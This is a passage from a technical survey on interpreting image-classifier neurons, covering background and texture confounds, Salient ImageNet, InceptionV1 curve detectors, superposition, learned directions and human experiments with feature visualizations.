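Xiao and colleagues cut objects out of pictures and pasted them onto other backgrounds to test what happens when the surroundings suggest something else. The tests above do not cover this case. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 82.3% of objects pasted onto a background from their own class and 76.3% of those pasted onto a background from a random class. Pasting leaves artificial edges in both sets, so the 6-point difference is due to the background's class. For other ImageNet networks, the difference was as large as 14 points.

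Xiao and colleagues also report that for 87.5% of objects, they could find a background that made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because they tried many backgrounds on each object.

To vary the mismatch between object and scene, Bersch and colleagues ranked the classes by how similar the object was to the one that normally belongs in the scene. In all 35 networks, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower for the least similar pairings than for the most similar. They also read a class from each patch of the picture in a vision transformer. In some misclassified pictures, many patches still indicated the right object, but the network lost that information when it combined the patches. A correctly labelled object neuron can therefore be active in a picture that the network gets wrong.

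### Texture and shape

A neuron that responds to grey wrinkles anywhere would be misnamed "elephant", even though an elephant's skin, unlike a riverbank behind it, is part of the animal. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested people and networks on 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's and 22.1% of ResNet-50's matched the shape.

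They then trained the same kind of network on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. The share of its answers that matched the object's shape rose to 81%. The preference for texture therefore depends on the training images and isn't built into the network's design.

Later studies have weakened the original claim. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the mixed images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines. They tested the network by removing one kind of information at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy when they smoothed away fine texture, but only 28% when they cut the picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shapes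 such as an ear or a wheel. On the shuffled pictures, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%. Shuffling also creates straight edges that no training photograph contains, so the 28% may exaggerate the network's dependence on local shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, finds fault with both earlier tests. Geirhos and colleagues allowed only 16 possible answers. When Kim and colleagues allowed all of ImageNet's classes, convolutional networks recognised the shape in 4% of the mixed images and the texture in 21%. With the 16 answers, the figures were 20% and 30%. For the same images, shape's share of the recognised cues is therefore 16% with all the classes and 40% with the 16 answers. People also disagreed a good deal about which textures the images showed.

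Kim and colleagues made a new set with separate shape and texture images, which people and networks recognise far more often. Convolutional networks correctly classified 46% of the shape images and 63% of the texture images. The two groups contain different classes, so these figures alone don't show a preference for texture.

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for the effect in ordinary photographs. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the usual texture of their class and photographs with another texture. This result is partly circular, because Hoak and colleagues identified each photograph's texture by comparing the network's class scores for it with the scores for pure texture images. If the network misclassifies a photograph as a honeycomb, its scores resemble those for honeycomb-like textures, so the method tends to assign the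 photograph one of those textures. Misclassified photographs will therefore often seem to have a texture unusual for their class, whatever caused the mistake. When people chose among four textures for each photograph, they agreed with the method 61% of the time.

### Sorting neurons into object and surroundings

The tests described so far measure whole networks, but Singla and Feizi (2021) had paid workers judge individual neurons in *Salient ImageNet*. Singla and Feizi call a feature core if it is always part of the object's definition. They call other features that tend to occur with the object, such as fingers for the class "band aid", spurious.

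They used a ResNet-50 trained on images with small alterations designed to cause errors, because earlier work had found the neurons of such networks easier to interpret. Its last hidden layer has 2,048 neurons. To choose which of them to check for a class, Singla and Feizi calculated

importance of neuron j for class i = (mean activation of j on images the network assigns to i) × (weight from j to i)

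A neuron's importance for a class is its average term in the weighted sum that gives the class score. The researchers kept the five most important neurons for each class.

For each pairing of a class and a neuron, workers saw the five images from that class that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps of the active regions, and versions of the images altered to activate the neuron even more strongly. The altered images help when a heatmap covers two things. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. The workers also saw a definition of the class and three ordinary photographs of it. They then said whether the neuron's feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers judged each pairing, and it counted as spurious if most of them chose either a separate object or the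 background.

| Classes | Pairings judged | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| 232 in the first study | 1,160 | 160 (13.8%) |
| the other 768 | 3,840 | 468 (12.2%) |

The second row comes from *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022), which extended the work to all of ImageNet. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that 137 workers took part in the same round of judgements. The extended study reports a combined total of 630 spurious pairings, although the two rows add up to 628. At least one of the five neurons was spurious for 357 of the 1,000 classes, and all five were spurious for 15 classes. More classes could be affected, since nobody judged the other 2,043 neurons for each class.

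The workers judged pairings of a neuron and a class because a neuron is core or spurious only in relation to a class. A neuron labelled "flower" would be core for "daisy" and spurious for "bee". Judging a pairing is also easier than naming a neuron. A worker who can't tell whether a neuron responds to fingers, skin or the colour pink can still see that the highlighted region lies outside the fish.

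Five images are a small sample, so Singla and Feizi also checked whether the neurons highlighted the same feature in many more images of the class. The neurons did so for 96.5% of the core pairings and 86.8% of the spurious ones, so about one spurious judgement in eight did not hold in the larger sample. Like network dissection, the procedure can also miss features that have no location, such as flat studio lighting, and Singla and Feizi acknowledge that it may not find spurious signals that heatmaps can't show.

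Singla and Feizi tested whether ordinary networks rely on the same features by adding noise to the highlighted regions and measuring the loss of accuracy. For "drake", a male duck, noise in the spurious regions lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise in the core regions lowered it by less than 5%. Across four standard networks, they found no significant difference in the loss of accuracy between the two kinds of region. This suggests that the networks rely heavily on the surroundings, although noise in a large stretch of water may lower accuracy more than noise in a small part of a duck because it covers more of the picture.

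In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus and colleagues (2023) had people sort components of a class's evidence instead of single neurons. The paper focuses on harmful spurious features, which implies that some are harmless.

### When context is good evidence

Ducks spend much of their time on water, so a network that uses the water to recognize them is arguably reasoning well, and "spurious" may be an unfair name for a feature that predicts the class. Xiao and colleagues note that human vision also uses context, and Sehwag and colleagues leave open whether their networks use legitimate context or exploit a bias in the dataset. Context is useful on ordinary photographs. When Bersch and colleagues put objects on plain backgrounds, accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points.

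Xiao and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on backgrounds by training a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds. The network became 17.3 points better at recognising objects on random backgrounds but worse on unaltered photographs. They also found that more accurate networks tended to get more information from backgrounds but lose less accuracy when the background changed. Sehwag and colleagues saw the same pattern. A network can therefore use context heavily and still recognise objects well without it.

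Whether context helps depends on where the network will work, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that half of all fish photographs in a collection show a tench, and that a hand is visible in 80% of the tench photographs and 10% of the others. Then

P(tench | hand) = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 89%

P(tench | no hand) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%

For this collection, ignoring hands would be a mistake. But suppose someone uses the same rule with an underwater camera in a lake where half of the fish are tench. No picture contains a hand, so the rule gives every fish an 18% chance of being a tench, when the right figure is 50%. The finger neuron responds as before, and "fingers" is still the right label, but its contribution to the tench score is now misleading.

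Singla and Feizi's definition doesn't depend on where the network is used, because a hand is never part of a fish. But it can't be used to decide whether the network should use the hand, and it works poorly for scenes. Sehwag and colleagues point out that scene datasets have no clear division into foreground and background. Snow is arguably part of what makes a place a ski resort, and it is hard to say whether the bushes that activated the crosswalk neuron belong to a street. For such classes, it makes more sense to ask whether the association will hold in the pictures the network will have to classify.

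Even a lasting association can be the wrong kind of evidence. In the X-ray example, a hospital's marks might continue to predict pneumonia for years if that hospital keeps receiving the sickest patients. But a doctor there already knows where the X-ray was taken, so she learns nothing new about the patient from the mark.

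## InceptionV1's curve detectors and its cat-and-car neuron

The labels in the earlier cases were often wrong, incomplete or hard to confirm. The label "curve" has stood up well to testing. It describes a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, the ImageNet network also known as GoogLeNet. A group at OpenAI spent months studying them. Curves are a useful test case because they fall between edges, which nearly everyone accepts that networks learn to detect, and objects such as ears, cars or faces, which many researchers doubt that single neurons detect. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) add in *Zoom In* that people have trouble stating their disagreement because they lack clear words for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

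Each of the ten neurons responds most to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. The label "curve detector" is right only if the curve itself activates the neuron, whatever the curve's colour or texture, and other things activate it rarely or weakly.

### Photographs from the whole activation range

The group studied neuron 379 most closely. Its value before ReLU averages about −200 over patches of ImageNet photographs and is positive for only 11% of them. The group sampled patches from every activation level, not just those that activated the neuron most strongly.

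| Value before ReLU | What the patches typically show |
|---|---|
| strongly positive | curves in the preferred orientation |
| weakly positive | curves that are too flat, slightly turned or otherwise imperfect |
| near zero | straight lines or no arc, and some curves turned by about 45 degrees |
| strongly negative | curves turned by more than 45 degrees |

If the neuron had a second, weaker preference for something unrelated, that preference should have shown up in the middle of this range, which a list of top images leaves out.

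Many of the image patches that activate neuron 379 most strongly show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have labeled it "clock". To check this, the group calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to neuron 379 by multiplying its activation by the connecting weight. These products and a constant add up to neuron 379's exact value before ReLU. Images generated from the contributions showed curves, so the clocks activated the neuron through their round outlines.

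One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 patches by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves in an opposing orientation. Sorting blind guards against seeing a curve because the neuron was active. The group had drawn equal numbers of patches from each band of 100 activation units so that strong activations were well represented. The categories separated cleanly by activation, but the neuron was also active for many patches that he had not counted as curves. Using the contributions, the group found faint curves in many of these patches. He had found faint curves hard to judge because he was seeing afterimages after hundreds of patches. This explanation is plausible, but the group knew that the neuron had been active when it looked for the faint curves, so that part of the check was not blind.

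The results are less clear at low activations. Strong activations are so rare that most of the curves in ImageNet probably fall where the neuron is weakly active or silent. Recall would therefore be low, as it was for the monarch butterfly neuron. The group did not publish precision and recall because labelling errors could dominate them. In a million patches, the neuron would be silent on about 890,000. If a labeller wrongly marked 1% of those as curves, the count of missed curves would rise by 8,900.

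The group instead weighted each activation by how often it occurs. For example, an activation of 10 in 10% of patches adds 1 to a neuron's average activation, as does an activation of 500 in 0.2% of patches. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of neuron 379's average activation. The group suggests that labelling errors and noisy images explain the rest. They may be right, but without the other tests, 55% would be weak evidence for the neuron's label.

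### Rotated photographs and drawn curves

When the group rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron, its activation fell gradually and the neuron for the next orientation became more active. A clock detector's activation would not shift to another neuron in this way, because a rotated clock is still a clock, with the same colours and texture. But rotating a photograph also turns everything else in it, including shadows and the horizon.

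Drawings avoid this problem. The group wrote a program that draws a single curve and varies its orientation and radius separately. These drawings contain no clocks or wheels and have no photographic style, yet some activated the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average ImageNet patch. Changing the colours or filling in the shape made little difference. The drawings rule out objects, backgrounds and photographic style as the cause. The crosswalk neuron, by contrast, did not respond to several computer-generated crosswalks.

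A neuron that responds to curves might also respond to any shape with edges in roughly the right direction. To test this, the group drew two straight lines meeting at an angle, then rounded the corner step by step. The neurons responded to the angle when one of its lines matched the direction of the preferred curve, and they responded more strongly as the corner became rounder. They also responded weakly to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations. The label "curve" is only approximate for those responses, although a straight edge can be regarded as a curve with an infinite radius.

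In the drawings, changes in angle or radius barely visible to a person could also shift a curve detector's activation by several standard deviations. Images generated to activate these neurons suggest that they respond slightly more strongly when short lines sit at right angles to the curve. Nobody knows why, but one proposal is that the neurons learned this from the spokes of wheels and the marks around the rims of clock faces. If so, they learned a mild confound from the training images.

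Drawings alone can also suggest the wrong label. Neuron 406 in the next layer, mixed4a, looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles. It also responded to photographs of the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, and the group concluded that "tilted circle" described it better.

### Reading the label from the weights

The tests so far measure responses to pictures that someone had to choose, but the network's weights do not depend on that choice. The layer before mixed3b contains simpler curve detectors, and each connects to a later curve neuron through a 5 × 5 grid of weights. When the two neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve. The later neuron thus adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along the path of a longer one. Early detectors for opposing orientations have negative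 weights at the same places.

In the layer after mixed3b, neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve neurons, as expected if the curve label is right. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that anything besides curves activates the curve neurons. But they found many smaller weights they could not explain, and they accept that some other stimulus might activate the neurons weakly or rarely.

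If the group's account of the weights is right, it should be possible to build a curve detector from it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did so by setting a network's weights, about 50,000 of them, by hand without copying the trained ones. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, its neurons behaved approximately like those of InceptionV1, but it works less well on varied colours and textures. The result therefore supports the account of how InceptionV1 detects curves, but does not yet fully explain how it ignores everything else in an image.

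### Why "dog" and "crosswalk" are harder to test

A curve has a mathematical definition, so a program can draw an image that is certain to show one. Ten orientations and ten radii make 100 drawings, which cover the main possibilities. Crosswalks vary in more ways, including stripe width, wear, road surface, viewing angle, lighting and surroundings. Ten values for each of these six properties would make a million pictures, still without accounting for cars, people and weather.

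A drawn or rendered crosswalk introduces a new confound, because it may lack some texture that the network learned from photographs. This hardly matters for curves, because bare lines activate the curve detectors strongly. Olah and colleagues suggest using a 3D model to produce dog heads from many angles, though they note that such tests take a lot of effort for complex concepts.

They consider the weights a more practical source of evidence for these neurons. For example, they traced a dog-head neuron back through several layers. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately, each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to both. When they removed the neuron for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. The weights also show that the position of the snout matters, so the label "dog head" fits better than "fur, eyes and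 a snout anywhere in the picture".

But this argument depends on the labels of the earlier neurons. A large weight from a "snout" neuron is evidence for "dog head" only if "snout" is correct, and researchers may have labelled that neuron from photographs of dogs. Curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, and researchers can test each step with drawings. A dog-head neuron is several layers further on, so its label depends on more earlier labels, any of which could be wrong.

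Some simple properties are easy to draw but hard to think of when labeling a neuron. InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth patches on the other. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by them, but concluded that the neurons help find the edges of objects, especially in front of a blurred background. The researchers had not expected to find neurons for the boundary between sharp and blurred areas, just as the list of candidate labels for the invented wildlife neuron left out blur.

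### Three explanations for the cat-and-car neuron

No single label fits neuron 55 in mixed4e, a later layer of InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* describes it as responding to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues list cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and consider it polysemantic. The dog-head neuron is not polysemantic, because the different-looking pictures it responds to all show dog heads.

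This mixture is probably not an accident of the probe images. If many photographs showed cats sitting on cars, a car neuron would seem to respond to cats, much as the carton neuron did. But images generated to activate the neuron, which don't come from a probe dataset, also show both animals and cars. It is also unlikely that the right concept is missing from the probe images and that cats and cars are just the nearest substitutes. The probe images come from ImageNet, which was also the training set, so the network probably wouldn't have learned a concept that ImageNet lacks.

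A visual property shared by cats and cars is harder to dismiss as an explanation. A cat's face has two shiny eyes side by side, and the front of a car has two headlights. This kind of explanation works for a neuron in *Feature Visualization*, neuron 143 in mixed4a. A generated image for it suggested the tops of dog heads, but further images and photographs pointed to fur texture. One photograph that activated it showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Anyone who missed that similarity would have seen dogs and spoons as an unrelated mixture.

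Olah and colleagues reject this explanation for the cat-and-car neuron. They report that the generated images show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a subtle feature that all three share. Cat legs also don't fit the paired-lights explanation. However, *Feature Visualization* warns that forcing generated images to differ from each other can add unrelated details, such as eyes, so the eyes are weaker evidence than they seem. A more direct test would use photographs of cats with closed eyes and of cars with the headlights painted out. If the neuron responds to paired lights, both changes should lower its activation.

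The shared property might also be one that people do not recognise. A reader's comment on the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a model with an internal signal for entropy, a physical quantity that rises when a system warms up and when two gases mix. A researcher who knew little physics would conclude that the signal had two unrelated meanings. Looking at pictures makes it hard to rule out this possibility for any neuron, but an analogy is not enough to support it for cats and cars.

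The remaining explanation is that the neuron responds to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues found an example of how this can happen. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom, and the next layer spreads this car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network has already detected cars separately before this mixing, so dogs and cars don't need to look alike for it to happen. *PURE* (2024) uses the same idea to split polysemantic neurons into purer features, according to which earlier neurons activate them. If cats and cars reached neuron 55 through different earlier neurons, that would be good evidence for unrelated features. This explanation seems the most likely of the three, but the published evidence for neuron 55 is mainly generated images and photographs, and there is much less of it than for the curve detectors.

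### More features than neurons

A network may mix features because it has more features than neurons, which researchers call superposition. For example, a layer with four neurons could represent six things by activating a different pair of neurons for each.

| Thing in the picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| piano | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
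| boat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| tree | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| clock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to cats, cars and pianos, so no single label fits it. But a later neuron can still detect cats by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtracting 1 and applying ReLU. Its output is 1 for a cat and 0 for each of the other five things. The method fails if a cat and a clock appear together, because all four neurons are then active, so all six things seem to be present. Superposition therefore works best for things that rarely appear in the same picture. Olah and colleagues make the same point about dogs and cars.

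Superposition is one hypothesis about why neurons are polysemantic, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other possible causes. A network could have fewer features than neurons and still spread each feature over several neurons. In the earlier example, content and style are each spread over two neurons, and adding and subtracting the neurons' activations recovers both features exactly. This kind of change of axes can't recover six independent features from four neurons, because it produces only four new axes. The cause of polysemanticity therefore affects what could replace neurons as the units to label.

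### Learned directions in place of neurons

That replacement is usually a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Like a neuron, a direction has an activation for every image, so researchers can label it in the same ways. Good directions are hard to find. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

Dictionary learning searches for directions from which it can rebuild the layer's activations:

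activations for an image ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

The directions d₁ to dₖ form the dictionary, which is the same for all images, and only the amounts z₁ to zₖ vary. Ideally, only a few amounts are above zero for each image. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns such a dictionary, often with more directions than the layer has neurons. Non-negative matrix factorization, an older method, allows no negative numbers in the directions or the amounts.

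Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on image classifiers in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They used K-means clustering to group images with similar activations and took the centre of each group as a direction. They scored each direction by the average visual similarity of its top five images, as measured by another network. This similarity measure agreed reasonably well with people's choices in an earlier experiment for early layers (an AUROC of up to 0.71) but not for later ones, so they restricted their main analysis to an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10.

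In that layer, the learned directions scored higher than the neurons. This gain is partly expected from the method, because images near the centre of a group have similar activations and so tend to look alike. In a further test, a program had to predict which of two images activated a direction more. The directions' advantage over neurons was largest when the program compared only average colours and smallest when it compared classes. A direction whose top images share a colour is easy to predict, but it may be responding to a background colour, such as green.

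### Three experiments with people

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested directions using human participants instead of a similarity score. They recruited 481 people for three online experiments on ResNet50 and VGG16, both trained on ImageNet. The study appeared in a journal in 2026.

Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on learned directions. In each trial, the nine images on the right strongly activated the neuron or direction, and the nine on the left were contrasting images. The participant chose which of two new images, shown between the sets, matched the set on the right. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Colin and colleagues used 80 neurons per network from many different layers. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most strongly, learned ten directions from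 the layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

Colin and colleagues noticed a flaw in their first experiment. If the images on the right showed fish and those on the left showed dogs, a participant could choose the fish without seeing which pattern activated the neuron. In the second and third experiments, they therefore chose contrasting images from the same or related classes where possible, drawing them from the 400 images that activated the neuron or direction least.

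| Experiment | Network | Contrasting images | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | any class | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II | ResNet50 | matched classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III | VGG16 | matched classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Directions did significantly better than neurons in each experiment, with margins of error of about 1.5 percentage points. If participants recognise the pattern in a share q of trials and guess in the rest, they answer correctly in q + (1 − q)/2 of all trials. By this rough estimate, q in the second experiment was about 52% for neurons and 70% for directions. That is a clear improvement, but participants still recognised a pattern for many neurons and missed it for many directions.

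With directions, participants also did better in deeper layers than in earlier ones, but with neurons this trend was weaker and not significant. The network's class scores were at least as sensitive to the directions as to the matching neurons. This matters because a direction could have coherent top images without affecting the network's answers.

The comparison may favour directions somewhat, because Colin and colleagues chose each direction from ten as the most common among the 300 images but did not select the neurons this way. They say future work should test directions learned from a layer's full activations. They also looked through the second experiment's trials and judged that matching the classes had only partly solved the problem with fish and dogs.

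Matching also helped with confounds. In the invented blur neuron example, the images on the right would show mostly wildlife with blurred backgrounds. Participants would probably think the neuron responded to wildlife if the images on the left showed cars, but the blur would stand out if those images showed wildlife with sharp backgrounds. This works only if the 400 least activating images include such photographs, and class is only one of many properties that can mislead.

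Colin and colleagues also found that participants did better on ResNet50 than on VGG16 when shown directions (85.1% against 81.5%), but not significantly better when shown neurons. To explain this, they measured how closely each direction lines up with a single neuron. The score is 1 if a direction uses only one neuron and 0 if it uses all of them equally. In the four-neuron example, the direction for "cat" would score 0.59. The average was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16, which they took as a sign of greater superposition in ResNet50. But features that spread over several neurons without outnumbering them would also lower the score. In another version of the abstract, they more cautiously call ResNet50's features "potentially more superposed".

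*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also finds that in AlexNet, neurons reflect the network's function less fully than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and are harder to interpret. But directions may not be clear in every network. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) asked people to predict where sparse autoencoder features would activate in new images. Features from networks trained with class labels were consistently easier to predict than those from self-supervised and foundation models.

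### The same confounds in a learned direction

A person can choose the right image without knowing the right label. Participants in the three experiments never had to name a pattern, and someone who thought "wildlife" would often pick the same image as someone who noticed the blur. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed separate tests of whether people can accurately describe a feature and whether they can predict where it is active. The description test comes closer to checking a label, but its result still depends on the images used to judge the description.

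Confounds can affect a direction at two stages, because researchers use images both to learn it and to name it. Suppose one neuron responds only to bees and another only to blurred backgrounds. In the images used for dictionary learning, all the bee photographs and no others have blurred backgrounds. Both neurons then have an activation of 1 on the bee photographs and 0 on the rest. A single direction that combines the two neurons equally can reconstruct these activations perfectly. Two separate directions could too, but a method designed to use few directions per image would favor the combined one.

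Here dictionary learning has merged two neurons that were already easy to label into one direction. "Bee" would be an incomplete name for this direction. Its top images all show bees, but a close-up of a coin on a blurred background would activate it half as strongly as a bee does. To learn bees and close-ups on blurred backgrounds as separate directions, the method would need images that show one without the other.

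## Feature visualization as a way around dataset correlations

If every photograph of a bee has a blurred background, ranking those photographs by how strongly they activate a neuron can't show whether the neuron responds to the bee or to the blur. Feature visualization, also called activation maximization, avoids this problem by generating new images, starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the image strongly activates a chosen neuron. Researchers produced the lighthouse picture for AlexNet and the cat-and-car images for InceptionV1 this way. Photographers' habits can still influence the images, but only indirectly, through the network's weights and the extra steps that make the images legible.

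### From noise to a picture

Training changes a network's weights and leaves the images alone, whereas feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. For each colour value of each pixel, the program calculates how much the neuron's activation would rise if that value increased slightly. These numbers form the gradient, and the program moves the image a small step in that direction:

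new image = old image + step size × gradient

A convolutional neuron's activation is usually the mean over its activation map. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 optimization steps for most of its images.

Optimizing an image only to activate a neuron fills it with fine, noisy patterns that activate the neuron strongly but mean nothing to a person. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. Nobody fully understands why the patterns form, but one cause appears to be that many layers skip positions. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves along a row two pixels at a time. It covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. The filter covers pixels 3 and 5 twice but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once, so the gradient tends to be uneven from one pixel to the next. In two dimensions, this unevenness forms a checkerboard,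 and each optimization step can add more of it to the image.

Researchers suppress the noise with a regularizer, a rule that favours some images over others. *Feature Visualization* describes three families.

| Regularizer | What the program does | What it assumes about images |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency penalization | penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at each step | neighbouring pixels are mostly alike |
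| Transformation robustness | shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly before each step | small movements don't matter |
| Learned prior | searches only among images that resemble real ones, for example those that an image generator can produce | images look like the generator's training photographs |

Each assumption can affect the resulting image. Frequency penalization discourages sharp edges along with noise. Learned priors give the most realistic images, but *Feature Visualization* notes that it may then be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior. BigGAN, for instance, generates tenches held in human hands. With BigGAN as the prior, the visualization of a neuron that responded only to fish might well show a fish in someone's hands, which would reintroduce the confound.

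Simple regularizers make it harder to tell whether a neuron responds to photographic style. A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels makes the optimized images for all neurons smoother, so a viewer can't tell whether an image is smooth because the neuron responds to blurred backgrounds or because of the penalty. The training data can also be used in handling colour. *Feature Visualization* rescaled its optimization steps using correlations between colours in the training images, and it leaves open whether this only speeds up the search or also changes the result.

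### The argument from causes and correlates

*Feature Visualization* argues that optimization separates what causes a neuron's response from what merely accompanies the cause. It shows photographs and an optimized image for each of four neurons in mixed4a, a middle layer of InceptionV1. The captions give two readings of each neuron: baseballs or stripes, animal faces or snouts, clouds or fluffiness, and buildings or sky. Someone who saw only photographs of buildings could easily overlook the sky behind them.

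Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. In photographs, the property that activates a neuron often appears together with properties that have no effect on it.
2. Optimization changes the image only in ways that raise the activation, so it does not add a property that has no effect.
3. Everything visible in the finished image therefore contributes to the activation.
4. People can recognise what the image shows.
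5. The neuron responds to the same thing in photographs.

In an idealized case, let b be the amount of blur in an image and w the amount of wildlife, and suppose that a neuron's activation is 2b. In photographs, b and w rise and fall together, so both seem to affect the activation. But raising b by 0.1 raises the activation by 0.2, while raising w by 0.1 has no effect. A program that follows the gradient from b = w = 0 will therefore increase b and leave w at zero, producing a blurred image without wildlife that may not exist in any dataset.

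This works only if the program can change b without changing w. A generator trained on ordinary photographs may be able to produce blurred backgrounds only with small animals in front of them. Searching its images for higher b would then raise w too, and the resulting image would contain an animal that contributes nothing to the neuron's activation. *Feature Visualization* describes this trade-off as a scale. At one end is no regularization, which avoids misleading correlations but has less connection to real use. At the other is searching the dataset itself, which is realistic but brings the correlations back.

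The premises about people and photographs are harder to settle by reasoning. Results from AlexNet were discouraging, since volunteers rarely recognised a common object in the images generated for its hidden neurons. But someone might learn a lot about a neuron from an image without being able to name what it shows, and later experiments asked people to predict activations instead.

### Predicting which photograph activates a neuron

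*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the kind of trial that the experiments on learned directions later used. People see nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly, and choose which of two new photographs activates it more strongly. The neurons came from InceptionV1, and the example images were either ImageNet photographs or synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

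In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. Without any examples, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the second experiment, 23 people chose correctly in 72% of trials with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Participants also did better with photographs when they saw only one example image (73% against 64%). Experts did no better than lay people, and neurons that researchers had picked for their clear visualizations were only slightly easier than random ones. Selective publication of attractive images therefore doesn't seem to be a large problem, at least for this task.

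One objection is that the comparison unfairly favors photographs, because the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are meant to help people understand how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but the objection is stronger when the dataset has confounds. As in the trials with learned directions, someone who mistook a blur neuron for a wildlife neuron would often choose the right photograph anyway. Part of the photographs' lead may therefore come from the correlations that feature visualization tries to remove.

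### Covering part of the picture

A fairer test would have people identify which part of an image matters, so that anyone who mistakes a correlate for the cause gives the wrong answer. The same group designed such a test, after comments from reviewers and audiences, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). They took photographs that strongly activate an InceptionV1 neuron, made two copies of each, and in each copy covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels with its average colour. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants chose the copy with the higher activation. If a neuron responds to a dog's eye and not to the whole face, the eye should be visible in the correct copy.

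Fifty crowd workers took part in each of five conditions, with 18 main trials per person. Two of the researchers also completed all the trials.

| Example images | Crowd workers correct | Researchers correct |
|---|---|---|
| nine synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| five photographs and four synthetic images | 67% | 68% |
| photographs blurred except for one important patch | 66% | 70% |
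| none | 60% | 62% |

The margins of error are 3 to 5 percentage points. The paper's abstract gives 68% for synthetic images, but its results section and figure give 67%. For the crowd workers, only the condition without examples differed significantly from the others.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. The synthetic images had a utility of 7 percentage points. If they made the answer clear in some trials and left accuracy at 60% in the rest, they made it clear in 0.07 / 0.40, or about one trial in six. Rules that use no information about the neuron did almost as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63% accuracy, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied region.

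The tie between synthetic images and photographs weakens the argument from causes, because this was the task where synthetic images should have done better. It doesn't prove that the two are equally good, since with these margins the experiment could have missed a real difference of about five points. The squares were also crude, since they can hide a snout but can't remove an object's stripes without hiding the object, or sharpen a blurred background. The result is therefore better evidence about parts of objects than about photographic style.

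### Nine networks and an automated score

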